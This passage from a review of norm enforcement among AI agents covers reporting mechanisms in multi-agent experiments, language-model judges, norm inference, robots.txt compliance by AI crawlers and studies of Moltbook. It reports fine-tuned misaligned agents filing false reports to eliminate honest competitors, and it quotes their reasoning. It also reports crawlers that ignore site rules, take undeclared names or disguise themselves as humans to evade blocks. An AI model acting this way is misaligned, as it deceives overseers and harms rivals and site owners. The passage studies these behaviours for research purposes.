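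Half the agents in every population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by further training models on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the training. They prompted the other bad agents to win by any means, and gave some of them a hint or an explicit instruction to use reports against rivals.

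In the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing for the rest of the run. The retrained agents soon began filing false reports against compliant competitors, without being trained or told to. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". On the social network and among the chatbots, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the deterrence condition, *q* had risen nearly to *p*, so complying no longer protected an agent.

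In the lake, by contrast, the retrained agents' reports were mostly true, probably because overfishing harms all the other agents, so even a selfish agent gains by removing the real offender. The agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective about whom they reported, and within three rounds their reports had removed most of the fishers. So the incentive to report honestly depended on the environment, and some agents ignored it.

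### Making reports harder to abuse

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four sturdier mechanisms:

- Checked: a small language model reviews the target's last three rounds of activity and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: the same check applies, but an agent whose report fails it is itself removed.
- RepVote: every agent has a reliability score. A report adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the target, and the small model checks the target once the total reaches 2/3.
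- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

If the small model has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, RepVote gives the agent a reliability of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *f* in the formula with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). After three rejected reports and none upheld, an agent's reliability is 0.33 under RepVote and 0.10 under EscRepVote.

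The difference matters most for agents that mix true reports with false ones. An agent that files ten false reports can keep its starting reliability by also filing 20 true ones under RepVote, but would need to file 330 under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over each run. They divided the area under the resulting curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 means that the mechanism did no better than chance. The table gives each mechanism's score with the retrained agents, then its worst score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

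| Mechanism | Social network | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. At its best, it wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest mechanism while catching the same share of violators. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to abuse reporting, because they filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies. On the social network with agents prompted to win at all costs, it caught as many violators as EscRepVote but wrongly removed about twice as many compliant agents.

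Escalation has a drawback that would not show up in only 15 rounds. Under EscRepVote, the reliability of any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually falls towards zero, however rare the mistakes are. An honest agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports would drop below its starting score by its 120th report, and its report alone would no longer trigger a check. On a platform that runs for years, the most diligent reporters would be among those affected. A designer could let old mistakes expire, though this would also clear liars' records.

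These experiments measure how well a mechanism sorts agents, not whether the prospect of removal makes them behave better. The agents saw a list of those banned but received no explanation. Half of the agents were bad, whereas violators are rarer in most real markets. Accusations would therefore be wrong more often there, making the sorting less reliable.

### How accurate are language models as judges?

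The scores depend on another language model, GPT-5 Mini, which checked each agent's output after the run and labelled whether the agent had violated a norm. Ye and Steinhardt compared its labels with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

| Environment | Same verdict | Violators it caught | Accusations the stronger model upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 88.8% | 75.7% | 93.8% |
| Chatbots | 80.8% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
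| Fishing | 81.5% | 75.8% | 96.9% |

The cheaper judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that the stronger model classed as violators. A true report against one of these missed agents would count as false, so the study may somewhat overstate the number of false reports. Even so, the agents' written reasoning leaves little doubt about the motives behind many of those reports. Among the chatbots, the cheaper judge also flagged 60 of the 339 agents that the stronger model cleared, or 18 per cent.

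Agreement between two language models does not show that either is right, since both may make the same mistakes. These figures also do not apply to the model that checked reports during the runs, which was far smaller and saw only the agents' actions, while GPT-5 Mini could also read the agents' reasoning.

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu compared five models' answers with human judgement, using 30 short stories about five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not jumping a queue. In some stories, a character obeys the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character breaks it and gets away with it, receives gentle advice or is scolded. The models answered eight questions about each story, and the same eight about a four-panel comic strip of it. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and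 outside readers who checked those for two of the norms agreed with at least 95 per cent of them.

On average, the models answered 95.3 per cent of the questions correctly from the text and 83.6 per cent from the pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 3 errors in 240 answers from the text and 18 from the pictures. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92 per cent correct from the text and 77 per cent from the pictures. A monitor that judges deliveries from photographs might therefore make several times as many mistakes as one that reads a written account. However, these models were already dated, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

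The hardest stories were those in which a bystander scolds the offender and then scolds the other bystanders for saying nothing. Median accuracy on these was 75 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent for ordinary violations. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such models to supervise enforcers, since a supervisor must notice when somebody fails to respond to a violation.

The test was also easier than a real dispute. GPT-4o wrote the stories to illustrate well-known norms, nobody in them lies to the judge, and six of the eight questions need only a yes or no. Doing well on it shows that a model understands what a violation is, but not that it can decide whether the wholesaler's claim about a flood is true.

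### Working out what a group enforces

The firms, advertisers and fishers in these experiments could read about the norms in their prompts, at least in the governed regimes. A newcomer to a workplace or an online forum often has to infer the norms from which behaviour gets people ignored. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer norms this way.

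In the experiment, a newcomer joins two other agents who are discussing hard multiple-choice questions. The two follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. If the newcomer's message satisfies the norm, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply "No response." without explaining why. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions. The 48 norms are arbitrary, and some use invented words, such as "velmish" for "a", so that a model cannot have learned them in training.

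Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten discussions rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, hardly helped. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that studied past discussions and rewrote the newcomer's message before the others saw it. Of the four designs they tried, the most successful edited the message to resemble the others' without first stating a rule. It satisfied the norm 61 per cent of the time.

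Messages satisfied the norm 69 per cent of the time when the component used Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 35 per cent for two smaller models. Success also varied with the type of norm, averaging 61 per cent for norms that required one small insertion, 32 per cent for norms about the whole message, and 17 per cent for norms that required an exact count. The last figure may partly reflect poor counting, since a model can correctly identify a requirement to use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

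### Norms and mere habits

Wynn and colleagues next gave the established agents some personal habits that nobody enforced. In one example, the norm required a lightning bolt, while individual agents also tended to use a star, the word "side" or the word "velmish". The component correctly identified the lightning bolt but treated all four as required in every message. In another case, the norm required the star, but the component identified "velmish" as the rule. Newcomers that followed the norm better generally copied more habits. Components that considered which messages the others had ignored copied somewhat less, but the pattern remained.

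Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside, because a message with all four marks is sure to satisfy the norm. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the language models did not become more selective. In nearly all the set-ups, both their answers and their compliance got much worse, and with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both measures fell by more than half.

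A pointless rule did help agents to learn in the berry game, but that game marked every violator for the others to see, so each violation of the rule was a clear example of something punishable. In the discussions, only a pattern of unexplained silences distinguished the enforced norm from a habit. The contrast fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that a group needs a public classification of wrongful conduct.

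This suggests that the market's operator should publish the delivery norm and give a reason for each verdict. If restaurants stopped replying to late sellers without explanation, a new seller's agent might conclude it had used the wrong greeting. Neither experiment tests this advice directly, because Wynn and colleagues never had the established agents explain a refusal.

### The missing comparison

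None of these experiments includes a condition in which violation is impossible. The agents in the berry game can always eat the forbidden berry, and the newcomer can break the hidden norm in any message. Firms can divide the market until the program suspends them, and advertisers can deceive users until a report leads to their removal. The comparison groups had no norm, a norm with no consequences or a weaker form of enforcement. The Cournot study therefore bears on whether enforcement works better than instruction. Ye and Steinhardt's study bears on which kind of enforcement is best for judging behaviour, but neither study shows how enforcement compares with regimentation.

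Adding such a condition would be easy in some cases, because the games already regiment a few rules for everybody. No firm can make more than 100 units, and no fisher can take more than 100 fish in a round. The Cournot market could also reject any plan that put more than 65 per cent of a firm's output into one product, just above the 64 per cent that competition produces in the example. That would end the division of the market immediately, without warnings or fines. But both firms could still make 30 units of each product and keep the price at $70, because the block covers only the kind of collusion its designer foresaw.

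Preventing deceptive advertising would also require a judge. The social network would have to check every post before publication, up to 960 in a run with 64 agents, whereas enforcement checks only the agents that others report. The same language model could do both jobs and would make the same kinds of mistake. If it misjudged an honest post before publication, the network would block that one post. The same mistake after a report would remove an honest agent for the rest of the run. An experiment could run both arrangements with the same judge and measure which does more harm.

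## Observation: norms among agents already deployed

In experiments, researchers choose the agents, write the norm and decide the consequences of violating it. Agents deployed on the web face norms that other people wrote, and the companies that run them gain or lose money by complying. The longest record of their conduct comes from robots.txt, a file that website owners have used since 1994 to ask visiting programs to keep away from certain pages. A shorter record comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

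### A request in a text file

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. AI companies run crawlers for several purposes and usually name each one. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it.

A robots.txt file lists rules in groups. A group that begins "User-agent: GPTBot" and continues "Disallow: /archive/" means that GPTBot should not fetch any page whose address starts with /archive/. Under the current standard, RFC 9309 (2022), a crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the group for all crawlers. Within a group, the longest matching rule applies, and if an allow rule and a disallow rule are equally long, the allow rule applies. A server's log normally records each page it sent and the name the visitor gave, so the owner can check every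 visit against the rules.

These rules are prohibitions that a crawler can violate, because the server will send the page anyway. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's statement that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Many website owners never write a rule for AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 of the files named no AI crawler. Eighteen disallowed at least one crawler that collects training data, and only three disallowed one that serves AI search. News publishers have more to lose than startups, which want people to find them. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) covers sites that work with TollBit, which monitors bots and sells access controls, and reports that 73 per cent of one group of these sites disallowed GPTBot by June 2025. On popular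 sites, the rules that exclude AI crawlers often don't mention them. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 per cent of the sites it examined disallow AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2 per cent disallow all bots.

### How often crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, came closest to an experiment. They posted a series of robots.txt files of varying strictness on one of their university's websites and studied logs from 36 sites. Over 40 days, they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. Compliance varied with the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the robots.txt file at all.

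A bot can comply without having read the file. For example, one that makes a single request a day will meet any limit on speed, and one that only opens the home page won't enter a forbidden archive. This may explain part of the drop in compliance under stricter rules, since few bots satisfy a total ban by accident. Anyone reading the logs can also blame the wrong operator for a violation, because any program can call itself GPTBot.

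TollBit, whose figures cover far more traffic, reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests went to disallowed pages in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. According to Digiday, the share had reached 30 per cent by the last quarter of 2025, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User.

The rising percentages are shares of all requests, so they can increase when more sites add a rule, even if crawlers behave the same way. Suppose a crawler never reads robots.txt and fetches 1,000 pages from each of ten sites. If one site disallows it, 10 per cent of its requests are violations. If three more sites add the same rule, the figure is 40 per cent. TollBit's sites were adding rules against newer bots during this period, which probably explains some of the increase, though nobody has published how much.

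A bot's compliance is better measured by the share of sites disallowing it on which it fetched a forbidden page anyway. A share of forbidden requests would not work, because a crawler that obeys a prohibition makes no request, so every forbidden request in the log is a violation. TollBit used roughly the site-based measure for the first half of 2026. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that disallowed them by name. The 15 per cent in the headline is a share of the page-fetching bots that TollBit identified, so it cannot be compared with the earlier 30 per cent of requests. A clean record may also be weak evidence of compliance. Only 9 per cent of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, so it has few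 chances to break a rule there.

All these figures leave out agents that conceal what they are. TollBit describes agents that operate an ordinary browser by remote control and look like human visitors in a site's log. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare found the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Crawlers can take new names as easily as traders can. TollBit has a commercial interest in alarming publishers, and Cloudflare also sells bot controls, but a log of declared bots would understate violations even if a neutral party kept it.

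### When a person asked for the page

Some of the disagreement is about what the norm covers. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. It had described the bot as compliant but removed that wording on 9 December 2025. Perplexity takes the same view of its page fetcher, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it, including the one that acts for users.

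TollBit ignores these distinctions and counts any request to a disallowed address as a violation. On OpenAI's reading, many of the violations attributed to ChatGPT-User are not violations. A publisher could answer that its robots.txt file names the bot, so the rule is clearly meant for it. OpenAI could reply that a browser doesn't consult robots.txt when its user clicks a link, and that ChatGPT-User does a similar job. Both arguments have some force, and no recognised body has decided between them. The web has a precise rule for matching addresses, but it therefore lacks the public classification of wrongful conduct that Hadfield and Weingast describe.

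By October 2026, it was fairly settled in practice which agents followed robots.txt. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises website owners that the file works for training and search crawlers but that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it. Search crawlers complied less in the logs that Kim and colleagues studied in 2025, but companies may have changed their crawlers since. An earlier study summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

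### A sign on the lawn

The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt and alleged that the bot's activity on some of its sites then increased. It sued OpenAI, arguing in part that ignoring robots.txt violated section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

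Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. Courthouse News reported that he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Stein as calling the rules "merely requests". A crawler needs no key or password to get past them and only has to ignore them, which is not circumvention. In a separate ruling, *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim with further allegations about how OpenAI and the industry understood the file.

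The court in effect distinguished enforcement from regimentation and treated robots.txt as a norm. It did not decide that crawlers may ignore the file without legal risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) describes the dismissal as partial, and ignoring the file might still matter under other laws. But the ruling gives site owners another reason to install a barrier that blocks crawlers, which would be more likely to count as a measure that controls access.

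### From requests to refusals

Site owners had already begun to refuse requests. A server can do this with the code 403, for "forbidden", or 402, for "payment required". TollBit found that such refusals, together with redirections, almost quadrupled on its partners' sites in the year to mid-2025. Fox recommends a 403 for any user-triggered fetcher that an owner wants to keep out.

Cloudflare turned this practice into a default. For new domains that join its network from 15 September 2026, it blocks training crawlers and agents acting for users from pages with advertisements, while still allowing search crawlers. Owners can change these defaults, but they matter a great deal because Cloudflare serves more than 20 per cent of web domains.

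Refusing a crawler's request is regimentation, but it works only on crawlers that the server recognises. If a server refuses every visitor that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User, an agent that passes for a person still gets in, so blocking by name gives builders a reason to stop naming their agents. Cloudflare tries to offset this with a "Verified" status. A bot without it stays blocked by default, and a bot that abuses a site's stated preferences loses it, so even this barrier depends on a judgement of past conduct.

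Blocking is also less precise than the norm it replaces. An owner may be happy for Google to index a page for search but not to train a model on it, and both uses start with the same fetch. Cloudflare treats Googlebot as a crawler that does both, so customers who block training will also stop it from indexing their pages for search. A written rule can separate the two uses. Some robots.txt files now do this with a "Content-Signal" line, including 26 of the 569 that Mehri and colleagues read, and Fox expects a standard opt-out from training in early 2027. But an owner cannot see what happens to a page after it leaves the server, so violations of these rules will be much harder to detect than a forbidden fetch.

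Keeping crawlers out can also hurt site owners. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss suggests that some crawlers obey the file, though publishers that disallow crawlers may differ from others in ways that also affect traffic. *terms.txt* relays a warning that robots.txt cannot distinguish commercial crawlers from those run by archives or researchers, so publishers reacting against commercial crawlers often exclude the others too.

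### Objections on Moltbook

Robots.txt tests whether agents obey a norm written for them, while Moltbook offers a chance to see whether they hold one another to norms. Agents post on Moltbook, and people can watch but are not supposed to post. Most of the agents there run on OpenClaw, a free program that a person installs on a computer and connects to a language model. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, which may mean reading posts, commenting or writing something new.

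Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as one that might lead other agents to act if it contained at least one word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to". This gave 7,173 posts, or 18.4 per cent. They used a second list to classify the comments, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

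Comments on posts with instructions enforced norms more often than comments on other posts did. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but they show it only in a chart, without percentages or the result of a statistical test, so its size remains unclear. Most comments matched none of the lists, and among those that did, endorsements outnumbered warnings.

The lists themselves could produce such a difference. "I should introduce myself" counts as an instruction. If one agent advises others to encrypt their passwords and another replies, "Agreed, plain text is risky", the reply counts as enforcement even though it agrees with the post. Posts about security tend to contain instructions and attract replies about risk, so their subject alone might explain the result. A fairer test would have people or a language model judge whether each reply objects to the post.

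The sample of comments is also thin. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and larger release of the same archive. Only 23.8 per cent of the posts that had comments according to Moltbook's own counter have any comments in that release.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a violation that software could identify exactly. In February 2026, agents began using posts to create and trade tokens under a scheme called mbc-20, and each of these posts contained a fixed snippet of code. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 such posts, 96 per cent of that day's posts in the data. Feng and colleagues then searched 160 communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with tokens, looking for posts in ordinary language about the scheme.

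| | Token posts appeared in the community | No token posts appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Communities that discussed the scheme | 30 | 60 |
| Communities with at least one complaint | 21 (70%) | 30 (50%) |

Of the 886 posts about the scheme, 305 were complaints, such as one about "zero actual conversations". Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in communities without token posts as enforcement across community boundaries. A simpler explanation is that agents saw the tokens elsewhere on the site, where they were highly visible, and complained in their usual community.

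Token posts appeared in 47 of the 160 communities, but the percentages also leave out the 17 that never discussed them. With those included, 21 of 47, or 45 per cent, complained. Agents published roughly 597,000 token posts, or nearly 2,000 for every complaint. It is also uncertain whether the tokens broke a norm, because Feng and colleagues inferred one from the communities' descriptions and counted communities whether or not they had a rule against tokens.

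### Whether the objections changed anything

A complaint on Moltbook is a judgement that carries no penalty. It can matter only if the offender reads it and cares, if other agents act on it, or if the people who run the site respond.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, give reasons to doubt that offenders often read complaints. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91.4 per cent of the discussions with comments, the original poster never commented. A poster might still read an objection and change without replying, but for most of the period the checklist did not tell agents to look at responses to their posts, and agents kept no lasting memory between sessions. Many agents did not stay long enough to learn anything. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7 per cent had been silent for more than two days when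 collection ended.

Other agents rarely acted on their judgements either. Moltbook lets members vote comments down, but only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used software to classify how comments related to the posts above them, and it classified 0.01 per cent of the relations as conflict. They found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. This may understate enforcement a little, since their software learned from human debates and could miss objections that agents phrase differently, and Feng and colleagues did find complaints. But it is hard to see how 305 complaints could have had much effect through downvotes or critical replies.

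Moltbook's operators had more influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instructions and measured what happened when they changed.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | A written ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
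| 25 February | A maths puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following others | Spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, which tells agents not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The 83 per cent drop in cryptocurrency posts after the ban is weak evidence that the ban worked, because posts on all other subjects fell by about 79 per cent at the same time. Cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. The week before the ban also included the peak of the token craze, which might have faded anyway. The share fell further, to 15.1 per cent in the week before 25 February, but jumped to 53.1 per cent the week after, so any effect of the ban was temporary.

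The results reported by Zerhoudi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. The puzzle was a hard constraint, but spam nearly doubled after its introduction, since solving a sum does not show that a post is worth reading. The number of posts halved in March after a sentence of advice that no limit enforced. New agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day under a limit of three, so even that limit may not have been strictly enforced. It seems to matter more whether an instruction is a step in the checklist that agents carry out every half hour. For example, Moltbook's general documentation had long recommended voting for good comments, but the share of comments with such votes rose only after the checklist included this step, from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

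This fits the Cournot experiment, where specific notices and fines together worked better than a general prohibition. It also suggests that complaints could matter by influencing the operators. They banned cryptocurrency five days after the token posts peaked and may have read the complaints, although none of these studies shows that they did.

None of these studies tracked what agents posted after receiving objections. Feng and colleagues looked at rewards and report that agents, especially those with high reputation scores, posted more after their most popular post. This is weak evidence that agents respond to feedback, because an agent's most popular post may have come early in its posting history. An operator could find out whether objections change what agents post by showing them to only a random half of the agents whose posts draw objections, then comparing the later posts of both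 halves.

Silence could not replace objections on Moltbook either, because 59.6 per cent of all posts there receive no comment. An agent whose post goes unanswered therefore learns almost nothing about the norms, whereas the newcomers that Wynn and colleagues tested could learn from being ignored.

### Causes, intentions and owners

Deployed agents and their builders do things that none of the experiments allowed. Ye and Steinhardt's advertisers could file false reports, but they could not take a new name, declare that the rules did not apply to them, or come back disguised as a customer. Crawlers or the companies behind them have done versions of all three. The sites' owners gave up on judging some crawlers and blocked them.

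The record of robots.txt also complicates the Cournot result. Like the written prohibition in that experiment, the file specifies no penalty, yet several large companies say they obey it, and some evidence supports them. This may be because the language models in the experiment chose for themselves in every round, whereas a company sets a policy for its crawler and answers for it in public. The second case is close to the model of Ågotnes and colleagues, in which each builder decides once whether its agent will comply. Companies may comply to protect their reputation, avoid lawsuits or win licensing deals, but server logs do not reveal their motives.

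A site owner also cannot tell from a log why a crawler broke a rule. If the log shows GPTBot on a forbidden page, OpenAI may have decided to ignore the rule, its crawler may be using a copy of robots.txt from before the rule was added, or someone else may be using GPTBot's name. OpenAI's documentation says that its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file. The owner has to ask OpenAI what happened before deciding whether to complain, wait or block the crawler.

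On Moltbook, it is often unclear who is behind the behaviour recorded in the data. Each agent has a human owner who can tell it what to write, so an indignant post about tokens may express the owner's annoyance rather than a conclusion the agent reached itself. The most active long-lived account performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which suggests a simple script. It is also doubtful that the agents act independently of one another. Many run the same program, follow the same checklist and may use the same few language models, and one person can run several agents. If 20 agents with one owner complained about the tokens in 20 communities, the data would appear to show 20 communities defending a norm.
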